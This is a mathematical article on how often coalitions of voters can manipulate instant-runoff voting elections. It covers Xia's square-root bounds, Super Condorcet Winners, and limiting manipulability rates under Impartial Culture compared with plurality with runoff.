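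The proof is by contradiction. If random lies almost never worked, the choice between *a* and *b* would hardly depend on where voters placed *c*. One could then use the rule to build pairwise contests that depended only on voters' preferences between the two candidates and almost never produced a cycle. Earlier quantitative versions of Arrow's impossibility theorem show that such a system must be close to a dictatorship or nearly always put one candidate at the top or the bottom, but IRV is far from both.

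Extending the result to more candidates was costly. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, consider rules that treat q ≥ 4 candidates alike and prove that at least 10⁻⁴ε²n⁻³q⁻³⁰ of all profiles are manipulable. Mossel and Rácz dropped the condition of equal treatment in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), with a floor of

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

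for k candidates. With four candidates and a million voters, the first floor is below 10⁻⁴⁰ and the second below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰. Such numbers reflect the generality of the proofs and are useless as estimates for any particular rule.

### Xia's theorem

Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, found the correct order for IRV, which he calls the single transferable vote. Fix the number of candidates at three or more and let voters follow Impartial Culture. For all sufficiently large n and every B ≥ 1, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate the election is

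Θ(min(B/√n, 1)).

The symbol Θ means that the probability lies between two positive constant multiples of the expression in brackets. For one voter, the probability shrinks at the rate 1/√n. Each further manipulator adds an amount of order 1/√n until the coalition has about √n members. After that, the probability stays between two positive constants but need not reach 1.

Friedgut and colleagues report that Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least on the order of 1/n under a class of rules that includes the single transferable vote. For that rule, the earlier gap for a single manipulator was therefore narrower than the range Xia gives, which is n⁻⁶⁷ to 1/√n. With a million voters, and ignoring constants, the gap ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. There had been no matching bounds for coalitions of varying size.

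The lower bound on the probability of manipulation is new, and its proof uses a compromise vote. In a small version of the election that Xia constructs, three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, A, C, and five rank C, B, A. A and B tie for last place with three first choices each, and the tie-break favors A, so B is eliminated and A beats C by 6 to 5. If one of C's supporters compromises by ranking B first, A is eliminated instead and B, whom this voter prefers to A, beats C by 7 to 4. C leads on first choices but would lose to either A or B in the final round, so C's supporters have good reason to choose between those two. Of the conditions this example needs, only the tie for last place is unlikely in a large election. Given that tie, the other conditions hold with a probability that does not approach zero as n grows.

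The theorem gives no usable percentage, because Xia leaves the constants unspecified and warns that they may be exponentially large in the number of candidates. It also covers only "sufficiently large" electorates. His construction needs at least 72 voters with four candidates and about 18.5 million with ten. This is a limitation of the proof, and manipulation may well follow the same pattern in much smaller ten-candidate elections.

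### Why the square root appears

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, give a geometric explanation. They describe a profile by the share of voters who hold each ranking. With three candidates this means six shares that add up to 1, so each profile is a point in a five-dimensional space. Every decision in an IRV count compares two sums of these shares. L and M have equally many first choices when

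x(LMR) + x(LRM) = x(MLR) + x(MRL).

This equation defines a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Three-candidate IRV has six of them, three for ties on first choices and three for ties in the possible final rounds. Four-candidate IRV has 24. The hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and the winner is the same throughout each region.

In an election with n voters, a voter who changes her ranking lowers one ranking's share of the ballots by 1/n and raises another's by 1/n. If distance is the sum of the changes in the shares, she moves the point representing those shares by 2/n, and k voters move it by at most 2k/n. They can therefore change the winner only if the point lies within 2k/n of a boundary between two winners. Conversely, if it lies within (2k − m!)/n of a boundary, where m is the number of candidates, some group of k voters can change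 the winner. The m! term is needed because shares can change only by whole ballots.

The actual shares typically differ from their expected values by an amount of order 1/√n because of chance variation. Under Impartial Culture the expected shares are all 1/6, and every comparison is a tie at that point, so all six hyperplanes pass through it. A typical profile is therefore about √n ballots from a boundary. The profiles that k voters can affect form a layer around the boundaries with a thickness of order k/n. Dividing this by the spread of 1/√n gives a probability of order k/√n that a profile lies in the layer.

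Manipulating IRV requires only one near-tie, and goals that require several are much harder to achieve. Xia shows that under most rules that award points by rank, the chance that B voters can profitably elect the candidate with the lowest score is of order (B/√n)^(m−1), because that candidate must be nearly tied with all m − 1 others.

Mossel and colleagues also studied coalitions of c√n voters. For every positive c, the limiting probability that some coalition of this size can change the winner is strictly between 0 and 1. This probability rises smoothly with c, so there is no critical size at which elections suddenly become vulnerable. Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports experiments in which a coalition of about √n members voting in unison could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time, and the transition did not sharpen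 as the electorate grew.

These results concern a coalition's power to change the winner, whether or not its members prefer the new one. Xia's theorem gives the same order of probability if every member must prefer the new winner, so under Impartial Culture that requirement lowers the probability by at most a constant factor.

The proven guarantee for large coalitions is very loose. In an electorate of n voters with three candidates, the formula in Mossel and colleagues guarantees that a given coalition can elect anyone it likes with 95 percent probability only once the coalition has about 460√n members. With a million voters, that is 460,000 people, nearly half the electorate, and a group that large is obviously powerful even without the theorem.

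### When the model changes

The square root depends on every comparison being tied in expectation. Suppose instead that voters draw their rankings independently in the committee's proportions, so that the expected shares of first choices are 3/9 for L, 2/9 for M and 4/9 for R. With a million voters, L's expected lead over M is 111,111 votes, with a standard deviation of 737. One voter can manipulate only if there is a near-tie for last place, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰.

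Xia proves that when the expected shares lie away from every relevant boundary, the probability that a small coalition can manipulate the election falls exponentially with n. The boundaries are hyperplanes that stay a fixed distance from the expected shares, while random variation around those shares shrinks as n grows. Whether a coalition succeeds then depends on its share of the electorate. In an electorate of a million with the committee's proportions, 54,000 compromisers would almost never be enough, and 57,500 almost always would be.

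Real elections such as the Denison contest are closer to this case than to Impartial Culture. Impartial Anonymous Culture lies between these extremes, because the candidates' vote shares vary widely between elections and only occasionally fall near a tie. With three candidates and n voters, the difference between two candidates' first-choice shares has a probability density of 1.25 at zero, so the probability of a tie is about 1.25/n.

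| Voters | Tie under Impartial Culture | Tie under Impartial Anonymous Culture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.49% | 0.0125% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.049% | 0.000125% |

In his paper on coalition size, Slinko proves that under this model the probability that k of n voters can influence an IRV election is at most a constant times k/n. The group can matter only if two candidates' counts are within about 2k of each other at some stage. That allows roughly 4k possible differences, each with probability of at most order 1/n. To keep a real chance of influencing the result as n grows, a coalition therefore needs a fixed fraction of the electorate, whereas under Impartial Culture about √n members are enough. Slinko explains that voters in this model resemble each other more, which makes close elections rarer.

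Xia also lets an adversary choose a different distribution for each voter. If voters remain independent and every ranking keeps some minimum probability, the chance that B manipulators succeed is at most of order B/√n. Impartial Culture is therefore a worst case among these models, up to a constant factor. An electorate of two opposed camps can produce a chance of the same order if their preferences average out to an even split.

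If changes to the ballots are correlated, the probability that a single voter can manipulate need not shrink as the electorate grows. It does not shrink in Xia's most pessimistic model, where a second adversary looks at the ballots and may alter a fixed share of them, however small, before the manipulators act. One percent of a million ballots is 10,000, and the typical gap under Impartial Culture is under 1,000, so the adversary can nearly always arrange a tie. Xia remarks that the adversary can be seen as doing the manipulators' work. The result shows that the reassuring rates depend on the changes being independent, but it is not evidence that real electorates tend towards ties.

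### Is a rare opportunity a negligible one?

Pattanaik's inference and the quantitative theorems seem to conflict because they use different standards of smallness. Friedgut and colleagues conclude that for reasonable rules nobody can hope manipulation will be negligible, even though its probability tends to zero. They use "negligible" roughly as computer scientists do, for something that shrinks faster than any inverse power of n. A one-in-a-thousand chance among a million voters is small by Pattanaik's standard but far from negligible by theirs.

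Neither sense settles what a voter should do, because a sincere ballot also matters only when it is pivotal. Take a supporter of L who is wondering whether to rank M first. Suppose M would beat R in a final. Let p be the chance of a near-tie between L and M for last place in which her choice decides who survives, and let q be the chance, given such a tie, that R would beat L. If *u* is the value she puts on each winner, her expected gain from the false ballot is

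p × [q(u(M) − u(R)) − (1 − q)(u(L) − u(M))].

The size of the electorate affects p, which shrinks like 1/√n in one model and 1/n in another. But p multiplies the good and the bad consequences alike, so it cannot change which ballot is better. If q is 0.8 and M is halfway between L and R in her estimation, compromising is the better choice among a hundred voters and among a million. (What she can know about q is a separate problem.)

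Rarity does matter when voting strategically is a burden. Studying the polls takes as much effort in a large electorate as in a small one, and some people dislike misstating their preferences. If p is small enough, a voter who cares only about her own benefit has no reason to make that effort. By the same reasoning, however, she would not vote at all, which makes this an awkward defense of sincere voting when millions turn out. Pattanaik's inference is a sound reason not to spend much effort on strategy, but it gives a voter who is already at the polling station, with a fair idea of the race, no reason to prefer a sincere ballot.

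Frequency also doesn't measure how much a false ballot achieves when it works. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure this by the number of extra sincere copies of her own ballot a voter would need to get a result at least as good as her best lie. Here is their IRV construction with nine voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
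|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | F | G | H |
| 2 | F | G | H | E |
| 2 | G | H | F | E |
| 4 | H | G | F | E |

When everyone votes sincerely, E drops out, then G, and H wins. If the first voter ranks G first, F drops out after E, and G beats H by 5 to 4. Suppose she instead votes sincerely and brings friends who share her ranking and do the same. With seven friends, E and H can still tie at eight votes each, and H wins if the tie-breaks go against her. She needs eight friends to give E a majority. In general, with n voters, one insincere ballot under IRV can be worth as much as n − 1 additional sincere ballots, or a million when there are 1,000,001 voters.

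The corresponding figure is about half as large for plurality. For the Borda count it is only m − 2, which is 2 with four candidates, and Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters equally and allows every candidate to win can guarantee a lower figure across all electorate sizes. IRV does badly by this measure, but it is a worst-case measure, and the profile behind it requires several exact or nearly exact ties at once. The result shows that a lone manipulator's effect can be large even when her opportunities are rare, but it gives no reason to expect such opportunities in an actual election.

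Bringing more friends who vote sincerely is not always a safe alternative under IRV either. In another example by Berker and colleagues, with 27 voters and five candidates, adding two to six copies of a voter's sincere ballot elects her second choice, but adding eight to eighteen elects her last choice.

Xia calls a probability of order B/√n good news for society if a manipulated election does little damage and bad news if it does a lot. A one-in-a-thousand chance of manipulation is tolerable when electing a club committee but might not be when electing a national government.

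The results for small groups also apply little to organized politics, because a party addresses a share of the electorate rather than a fixed number of people. Australian parties can issue how-to-vote cards with a tactical ranking, though Berker and colleagues note that voters have punished parties for doing so. If a party persuades 6 percent of a million voters, it has 60,000 ballots, sixty times √n, and the bounds for small coalitions do not apply. Even a coalition of unlimited size cannot always succeed. With three candidates under Impartial Culture, the limiting manipulability rate is strictly below 1, a result that de Panafieu and colleagues credit to Lepelley and Valognes.

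## Coalitions of any size when every ranking is equally likely

Under Impartial Culture, a coalition of fixed size can change the result in its favor less often as the electorate grows. But if coalitions can be any size, one can include every voter who prefers a given challenger to the sincere winner, which is about half the electorate. Under many voting rules, a coalition that large can almost always succeed. Under IRV with three candidates, some coalition can elect a candidate its members prefer to the sincere winner in only about 17 percent of large elections.

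### When a majority prefers someone else

If IRV elects W but a majority prefers X to W, that majority can elect X by ranking X first. In the election with L, M and R, the 60 voters who prefer M to R could elect M this way. M was the Condorcet winner there, but the argument also works without one, for example when the majority preferences of nine voters form a cycle.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
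|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Under IRV, C drops out first and A beats B by 6 to 3. Five voters prefer C to A, and if the three who rank B first all move C to the top, C has five of the nine first choices. (Even one of them would be enough. B would then drop out with two votes, and C would beat A by 5 to 4.)

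In a cycle, every candidate loses head-to-head to another, so whoever wins, some majority can successfully compromise. Exact ties aside, IRV can therefore be immune to manipulation only at profiles where it elects a Condorcet winner.

Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, calls the property behind this argument the informed majority coalition criterion. A rule satisfies it if any majority that knows how everyone else will vote can elect whomever it likes. Plurality and plurality with runoff satisfy it too.

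When IRV does not elect a Condorcet winner, the profile is already manipulable, so electing that candidate instead cannot increase manipulability there. *Condorcet criterion and reduction of coalitional manipulability* (2016) proves that, for a large class of rules, electing the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise using the original rule reduces manipulability. For IRV, the modified rule is called Condorcet-IRV.

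The change creates no new opportunities for manipulation. Ties aside, if IRV is immune at a profile, its winner W is the Condorcet winner, so both rules elect W. A coalition that prefers X to W already ranks X above W on its sincere ballots, so it cannot reverse W's majority over X or make X the Condorcet winner. X can therefore win under Condorcet-IRV only if the false ballots leave no Condorcet winner and the ordinary IRV count elects X. But then the same ballots would also elect X under IRV, which contradicts IRV's immunity.

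The change may still leave a particular election manipulable, though by different voters. In the election with L, M and R, Condorcet-IRV elects M. But if at least 14 of R's 40 supporters falsely rank L above M, then L beats M, M beats R and R beats L, so there is no Condorcet winner and the IRV count elects R. R's supporters can therefore gain by burying M, a tactic that does nothing under IRV.

### The Super Condorcet Winner

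Being a Condorcet winner is necessary for immunity but not enough. In the pushover example, C beat both rivals, but a few of A's supporters could still eliminate C. Durand therefore introduced a stronger condition in 2025.

For any set S of candidates, count the ballots that rank *c* above every other member of S. This is the first-choice count *c* would have if officials had eliminated everyone outside S. Candidate *c* is a Super Condorcet Winner if, for every set S that contains *c* and at least one other candidate,

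first-choice count of *c* in S > n/|S|,

where n is the number of voters and |S| the number of candidates in S. Since the counts in S add up to n, the right-hand side is the average count.

For sets of two, the condition requires *c* to win every head-to-head contest, and for the full set it requires an above-average share of first choices. With three candidates, these are the only conditions, two head-to-head and one on the first count, so a Super Condorcet Winner is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first choices. With m candidates, each candidate has 2^(m−1) − 1 conditions to meet, or seven when m is 4.

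In larger fields, the Super Condorcet Winner condition is easier to meet than Green-Armytage's requirement that a Condorcet winner have more than a third of all first choices. With five candidates, a Super Condorcet Winner needs more than 20 percent on the first count, but also more than 25 percent in every set of four and more than a third in every set of three. This includes sets that the sincere count never reaches, because manipulators may be able to bring about any of them by changing the order of elimination.

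A Super Condorcet Winner always wins under IRV, and no coalition can prevent it. Suppose *c* is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition manages to elect *d* instead. The proof follows the count to the round in which *c* drops out:

1. Let S be the set of candidates still in the race at the start of that round. It contains *c*, and it contains *d*, who goes on to win.
2. Consider the voters who sincerely rank *c* above everyone else in S. They prefer *c* to *d*, so none of them belongs to the coalition, and their ballots are unchanged.
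3. All those ballots count for *c* in this round. The count for *c* is therefore at least as high as it would be in S with sincere ballots, which is more than n/|S|.
4. The average count in this round is n/|S|, and the lowest count cannot exceed the average. So *c* does not have the lowest count and cannot drop out, which is a contradiction.

With an empty coalition, the same steps show that *c* wins when everyone votes sincerely. The coalition's size and the arrangement of its false rankings make no difference. Its members also gain nothing by leaving candidates off their ballots, because when such a ballot stops counting, the average count falls and *c* is even further above it.

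Durand gives a small profile that illustrates the proof.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A has 4 first choices, more than the average of 11/3. Head to head, A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2, receiving more than 11/2 votes each time. A is therefore a Super Condorcet Winner despite trailing B on the first count. C is eliminated, both of C's ballots go to A, and A wins by 6 to 5.

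B's five supporters come within one vote of winning. To beat A they must keep A out of the last round, as in any manipulation of IRV. They can't change A's four ballots, so B and C would each need at least 4 votes, or 8 in total, and only 7 ballots remain. If one of B's supporters votes for C, C still drops out, with 3 votes. If two do, B is left with 3 votes and drops out instead. C's two supporters are in an even weaker position, since no one else prefers C to A.

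A candidate can be very strong in head-to-head contests and still fall far short of this condition. In another of Durand's examples, one of nine voters ranks A first, and the other eight split equally among four rivals and all rank A second. A beats each rival by 7 to 2, and no coalition could stop A from winning under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. But A has only one first-place vote, against an average of 1.8 per candidate, and IRV eliminates A first, then elects a rival whom seven of the nine voters rank below A.

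### Immunity without a Super Condorcet Winner

Some profiles are immune even though nobody meets the condition. Durand's thesis contains an example with 17 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | C | D |
| 4 | W | D | C |
| 8 | C | W | D |
| 4 | D | W | C |

D drops out with 4 votes, and W beats C by 9 to 8. W is the Condorcet winner but has only 5 first choices, below the average of about 5.67, so C's eight supporters can get W eliminated. If two of them rank D first, C and D have 6 votes each and W drops out with 5. But W's ballots then split 1 to C and 4 to D, and D, the candidate C's supporters like least, wins by 10 to 7.

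If one supporter of another candidate ranked D first and the tie-break went against W, D would still win by 9 to 8. But D's four supporters cannot keep D out of last place on the first count, so the profile is immune, although W is vulnerable to elimination.

If the last round took place on a separate day, the two voters who had voted for D could switch back to C, and C would beat D by 9 to 8. The two-round system is therefore manipulable at this profile, while plurality with runoff and IRV, where each voter submits only one ranking, are not.

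In both versions the coalition needs W's count to be low and needs to control who replaces W. In this example, a coalition using fixed rankings cannot control the replacement, and every member cares who replaces W because none of the 17 voters ranks W last. But under Impartial Culture, a large electorate contains many voters who rank the winner last and would welcome any replacement.

### Rules that half the electorate can almost always overturn

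Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*, fixed the number of candidates and let the number of voters grow. As de Panafieu and colleagues summarize their results under Impartial Culture, the manipulability rate tends to 1 for Maximin, for Coombs' rule with three candidates, and for every rule that awards points by rank except veto. (Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best, Coombs' rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, and veto elects the candidate with the fewest last places.)

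Plurality shows how easily this happens. With a million voters and three candidates, the winner has about 333,000 first choices, and about 500,000 voters prefer any given rival to the winner. If they all vote for that rival, the rival wins by about 500,000 votes to 333,000. Random variation in the vote totals is far too small to change this result.

Under Maximin, the coalition that prefers X to W can bury W below the third candidate, Y. Against Y, W then gets votes only from those who sincerely rank W first, about a third of the electorate. X still gets about half of the votes against W and more than half against Y. X wins because its worst result is about a half, compared with about a third for W.

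Veto is an exception for much the same reason as IRV. The voters who rank a losing candidate X last all prefer the current winner, so X's supporters cannot reduce X's number of last places. They can elect X by spreading their last places over the other candidates, but only if X has fewer last places than the average candidate. Under Impartial Culture, each candidate's expected number of last places equals the average, so random variation determines whether X falls below it. With three candidates, a rival of the winner is also below average in half of large elections, so the limiting rate of manipulability for veto is one half.

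Kim and Roush also studied a rule, now named after them, that repeatedly eliminates every candidate with more than the average number of last places. Its limiting rate is also below 1. In 1999, Lepelley and Valognes added a third exception, plurality with runoff with three candidates, which is equivalent to IRV with three candidates.

That left open which of the two rules would keep the advantage with more candidates. De Panafieu and colleagues (2026) prove that the limiting rate for plurality with runoff reaches 1 with four candidates, while the rate for IRV stays below 1 for any fixed number of candidates.

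### Four candidates: runoff and IRV part ways

Plurality with runoff loses its protection against manipulation when coalitions can be any size. Suppose there are a million voters and four candidates, and about the same number of voters hold each ranking. W wins, but about 500,000 voters prefer X to W. They agree that 70 percent of them will rank X first and 30 percent will rank Y first. X then gets about 350,000 first-place votes, Y about 275,000 and W about 250,000, so W misses the runoff, and X beats Y by about 517,000 votes to 483,000.

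| Candidate | From sincere voters | From the coalition | First count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Y | 125,000 | 150,000 | 275,000 |
| W | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Z | 125,000 | 0 | 125,000 |

X and Y reach the final. About 167,000 of the sincere voters rank X above Y, so X wins with about 517,000 votes.

With m candidates, if a share α of the coalition ranks X first and the rest rank Y first, Y finishes ahead of W when α < (m − 1)/m, and X wins the final when α > 2/3. With four candidates, any share between 2/3 and 3/4 works, and the range widens as candidates are added. With three candidates, both limits are 2/3, so no share satisfies both conditions, and whether a plan can succeed depends on random variation in the votes.

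With the same false ballots, IRV eliminates Z first. Of Z's 125,000 ballots, about 83,000 pass to W and 42,000 to Y, giving X 350,000, W 333,000 and Y 317,000. Y drops out next, and W wins the last round against X if a majority sincerely prefers W to X. The coalition could transfer more of its ballots to Y, but by the time Y catches up with W, all three candidates have about 333,000 votes, and the coalition again faces the narrow margins of a three-candidate election.

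Plurality with runoff compares W with the full field and then goes straight to a two-candidate final. W has only a quarter of the first choices in the full field, and the coalition has more votes than it needs. Under IRV, the coalition has to eliminate W from some set of remaining candidates, and W starts with about the average number of votes in every such set. The coalition cannot reduce that number, so even half a million voters cannot eliminate W if W is slightly above average in every set.

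### How a small coalition exploits one weak set

If W is below average in even one set, a large electorate under Impartial Culture is almost always manipulable. De Panafieu and colleagues prove this by constructing a coalition of voters who all rank W last. These voters prefer every other candidate to W, so they do not need to decide who will replace W.

Suppose 2,400 voters rank four candidates, W, X, Y and Z, and each of the 24 possible rankings has about 100 supporters. When everyone votes sincerely, Y is eliminated first, then X, and W beats Z by 1,215 to 1,185. W would be vulnerable in a three-way race against X and Y, with 793 votes against an average of 800. The coalition therefore has to get Z eliminated first and then make W finish last among the remaining three.

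Everyone in the coalition has the true ranking Z, X, Y, W. Twenty-four of them submit X, Y, Z, W, and another nine submit Z, Y, X, W.

| Candidate | First count, all sincere | First count, 33 false ballots | Count without Z, sincere rankings | Count without Z, 33 false ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 601 | 601 | 793 | 793 |
| X | 604 | 628 | 822 | 813 |
| Y | 586 | 586 | 785 | 794 |
| Z | 609 | 585 | – | – |

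The 24 manipulators who no longer rank Z first reduce Z's total to 585, one vote below Y, so Z is eliminated. Their ballots then count for X, as their sincere ballots would have, so they don't change the totals of the other three candidates. Y would have been last of the three with 785 votes, but the nine manipulators who still rank Z first have their ballots transferred to Y instead of X. This raises Y to 794 and leaves W last with 793. X and Y meet in the final round, and all 33 manipulators prefer either of them to W.

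The general construction works in the same way. Suppose W is below average in a set made up of W and some opponents. Some manipulators move those opponents above all the candidates outside the set, keeping the opponents in their sincere order, until the outsiders drop out. Others leave the outsiders at the top of their ballots, where they do not affect those early rounds, and rearrange only the opponents. They take votes from opponents with more than they need and give them to those with too few, until every opponent is ahead of W. If W's count in the set is *p* and there are ℓ opponents, this is possible as long as

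p ≤ (n − ℓ)/(ℓ + 1).

This is slightly stricter than being below average, because counts are whole numbers and the argument should not depend on tie-breaking.

The gaps that the coalition has to overcome are random deviations of order √n. For any exponent δ greater than 1/2, the number of manipulators is at most of order n^δ, so their share of the electorate tends to zero. In an electorate a thousand times larger, typical gaps would be about 32 times larger, and the 33 manipulators would become about 1,000 out of 2.4 million, or 0.04 percent. A coalition only somewhat larger than √n can therefore do almost everything that one of unlimited size can, and Xia's probabilities for growing coalitions level off at the probability for a coalition of unlimited size.

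The proof also has to show that two kinds of exception become rare. In the first, the number of voters with some ranking differs from n/m! by n^δ or more, and the probability of this falls faster than any power of 1/n. In the second, a candidate is below average by so little that the stricter inequality fails, which has a probability of order 1/√n. De Panafieu and colleagues conclude that under Impartial Culture, with probability tending to 1, IRV is immune if and only if a Super Condorcet Winner exists.

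The bounds in the proof are very conservative. With four candidates, the coalition it constructs needs more voters than are available unless the electorate exceeds 1.3 million, although 33 voters out of 2,400 were enough in the example. In simulations of 100,000 profiles for each electorate size, the observed rates agree closely with the predicted limits.

The equivalence also holds for the exhaustive ballot, a version of IRV in which people vote again after every elimination. Its manipulability rate is at least IRV's, because voters have more freedom to change their votes, and at most the probability that no Super Condorcet Winner exists. These bounds coincide in the limit, so the difference between one ranking and separate rounds, which decided the 17-voter example, does not affect the limiting rate under Impartial Culture.

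The manipulators would need very precise information. In the example, the manipulation works only if 9 to 28 voters switch from X to Y, a range of less than one percent of the electorate. With 2.4 million voters, the range would be a few hundredths of a percent, far below the error of any poll. Someone with all the ballots could find these opportunities after the election, but a campaign could hardly plan for them.

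### The probability for three candidates

The remaining step is to find the probability that a Super Condorcet Winner exists. Pritchard and Wilson note that the tally of a large electorate under Impartial Culture approximately follows a multivariate normal distribution. Each condition for a given candidate is that a certain sum of ballots is above its mean. The probability that the candidate meets all the conditions is therefore the probability that a set of correlated normal variables are all above their means.

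Let S and T be two sets of opponents of *c*. A random voter ranks *c* above everyone in S with probability 1/(|S| + 1), and above everyone in both sets with probability 1/(|S ∪ T| + 1). The covariance of the corresponding counts, per voter, is

H(S, T) = 1/(|S ∪ T| + 1) − 1/((|S| + 1)(|T| + 1)).

With three candidates, *c* has the opponents *a* and *b*, and there are three counts to consider:

- The number of voters who prefer *c* to *a* has variance 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per voter, and so does the number who prefer *c* to *b*. Their covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so their correlation is 1/3.
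- The number who rank *c* first has variance 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Its covariance with either head-to-head count is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, which gives a correlation of 1/√2.

For three normal variables with mean zero and correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃, the probability that all are positive has a simple formula:

1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂ + arcsin ρ₃)/(4π).

Since arcsin(1/√2) is π/4, the two correlations of 1/√2 together contribute 1/8. The probability that *c* is a Super Condorcet Winner is therefore 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(4π), or about 0.277. There can be at most one such candidate, so the probability that any of the three qualifies is three times as large, about 0.831. The limiting manipulability rate is what remains:

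1/4 − (3/(4π)) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.169.

A candidate who satisfies one of the three conditions is more likely to satisfy the others, and this correlation makes a large difference to the manipulability rate. If the conditions were independent, each candidate would satisfy all three with probability 1/8, and the rate would be 62.5 percent.

The two-variable version of the formula gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, which is 3/4 + (3/(2π)) arcsin(1/3), or about 0.912. In the other 8.8 percent or so of large three-candidate elections, the majority argument applies whoever wins. In another 8.1 percent, a Condorcet winner exists but has less than a third of the first choices. These two cases make up the 16.9 percent.

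The 8.8 percent is also a lower bound on the probability of manipulation for every rule under which an informed majority can elect whomever it wants, and IRV's probability is about twice that. Kim and Roush proved that among rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, there is a highest achievable probability of immunity in the limit, which is strictly between 0 and 1 with three candidates. Nobody has established whether IRV reaches it. Durand's thesis compares the best possible rules for very small electorates. With five voters and three candidates, Condorcet-IRV is the only optimal rule.

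### What happens as candidates are added

For m candidates, write d = 2^(m−1) − 1 for the number of conditions and H for the d-by-d matrix of covariances. De Panafieu and colleagues show that the limiting probability that a Super Condorcet Winner exists is

m / √((2π)^d det H) × ∫ exp(−xᵀH⁻¹x/2) dx,

with the integral taken over all vectors *x* whose d coordinates are positive. This is the same calculation as before, with d correlated variables in place of three. A direct calculation from the numbers of voters with each ranking would need m! − 1 dimensions. For ten candidates that is 3,628,799, compared with 511 in the formula above.

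Beyond three candidates they evaluate the integral numerically, with an error of at most 0.15 percentage points.

| Candidates | Conditions per candidate | Limiting rate, IRV | Limiting rate, plurality with runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 34.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 15 | 49.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 31 | 62.2% | 100% |
| 7 | 63 | 71.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 127 | 78.5% | 100% |
| 9 | 255 | 83.8% | 100% |
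| 10 | 511 | 88.0% | 100% |
| 11 | 1,023 | 91.1% | 100% |
| 12 | 2,047 | 93.3% | 100% |
| 13 | 4,095 | 95.0% | 100% |
| 14 | 8,191 | 96.2% | 100% |

The rate for IRV never reaches 100 percent for a fixed number of candidates. If some voters move a candidate from last place to first, that candidate's count rises in every set, so all the conditions can hold together, however many there are. Random variation makes them all hold with positive probability.

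But the rate approaches 100 percent as the number of candidates grows, because a Super Condorcet Winner has to be a Condorcet winner, and under Impartial Culture these become rare in large fields. A candidate's margins against different rivals have a correlation of 1/3, so each margin behaves like the sum of a shared component, which reflects how well the candidate happened to do overall, and a separate random component for that rival. With more rivals, the lowest of the separate components is likely to be lower, so the shared component has to be higher for the candidate to beat everyone. In a large field of m candidates, the chance that a given candidate beats everyone falls roughly like 1/m². Any of the m candidates might do it, so the chance that one of them does falls roughly like 1/m.

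The conditions on larger sets further reduce the probability that an election is not manipulable. With four candidates, about 17.5 percent of large elections have no Condorcet winner, but 34.7 percent are manipulable. As with three candidates, about half of the manipulable elections have a Condorcet winner who is below average in some larger set.

The theorem that IRV's manipulability rate stays below 1 therefore matters much more with four candidates than with fourteen. With four, IRV is immune to manipulation in nearly two thirds of large elections, while plurality with runoff is immune in almost none. With fourteen, IRV's rate of 96 percent differs in principle from 100 percent, but the difference would be little reason to choose one voting rule over another.

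### Is Impartial Culture a worst case?

Impartial Culture gives no candidate any real advantage, so small random deviations determine whether IRV is manipulable. Durand points out that the model also predicts no Condorcet winner in a substantial share of elections, whereas Condorcet winners are extremely common in recorded data. The table therefore does not show that half of all five-candidate IRV elections are manipulable.

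To support treating the model as a worst case, de Panafieu and colleagues cite, among other work, a 2003 result by Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman that the model maximizes the probability of majority cycles. This is relevant evidence because every cycle makes IRV manipulable. It also makes sense that a general advantage for one candidate would make IRV less manipulable. The advantage raises that candidate's expected count above the average in every set of candidates that includes them, and even a slight advantage eventually outweighs random variation as the electorate grows.

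IRV is more manipulable in an electorate with two strong wings and a broadly acceptable candidate in the middle than it is under Impartial Culture. When a large electorate draws its rankings in the proportions of the nine-member committee, M almost certainly drops out first and R wins, although about 5/9 of the voters prefer M to R. The manipulability rate therefore tends to 1, compared with 16.9 percent under Impartial Culture. Impartial Culture is close to a worst case only compared with electorates that lean towards one candidate in both first choices and head-to-head contests.

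The comparison between rules is probably more reliable than the percentages. In *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, Lepelley and Valognes (2003) calculated the coalitional manipulability of eight rules in three-candidate elections while varying the similarity of voters' preferences. The order of the rules could depend heavily on that similarity, but they found that IRV was the least manipulable of the eight at every level.

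Impartial Culture is less useful for comparing the other rules with one another. Durand notes that the limit cannot be used to rank them because so many have a limiting rate of 1. Plurality, Borda and Maximin all share this limit, even though they may differ considerably in electorates where one candidate has an advantage.

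## Large electorates that lean slightly towards one ranking

IRV's limiting manipulability rates of 17 percent with three candidates and 50 percent with five depend on the Impartial Culture assumption that every ranking is equally likely. If one ranking is even slightly more likely than the others, IRV's rate falls to zero as the electorate grows, while most other rules stay manipulable until that ranking's advantage is considerable. But in an electorate with two strong wings and a weak center, IRV's rate can rise to 100 percent.

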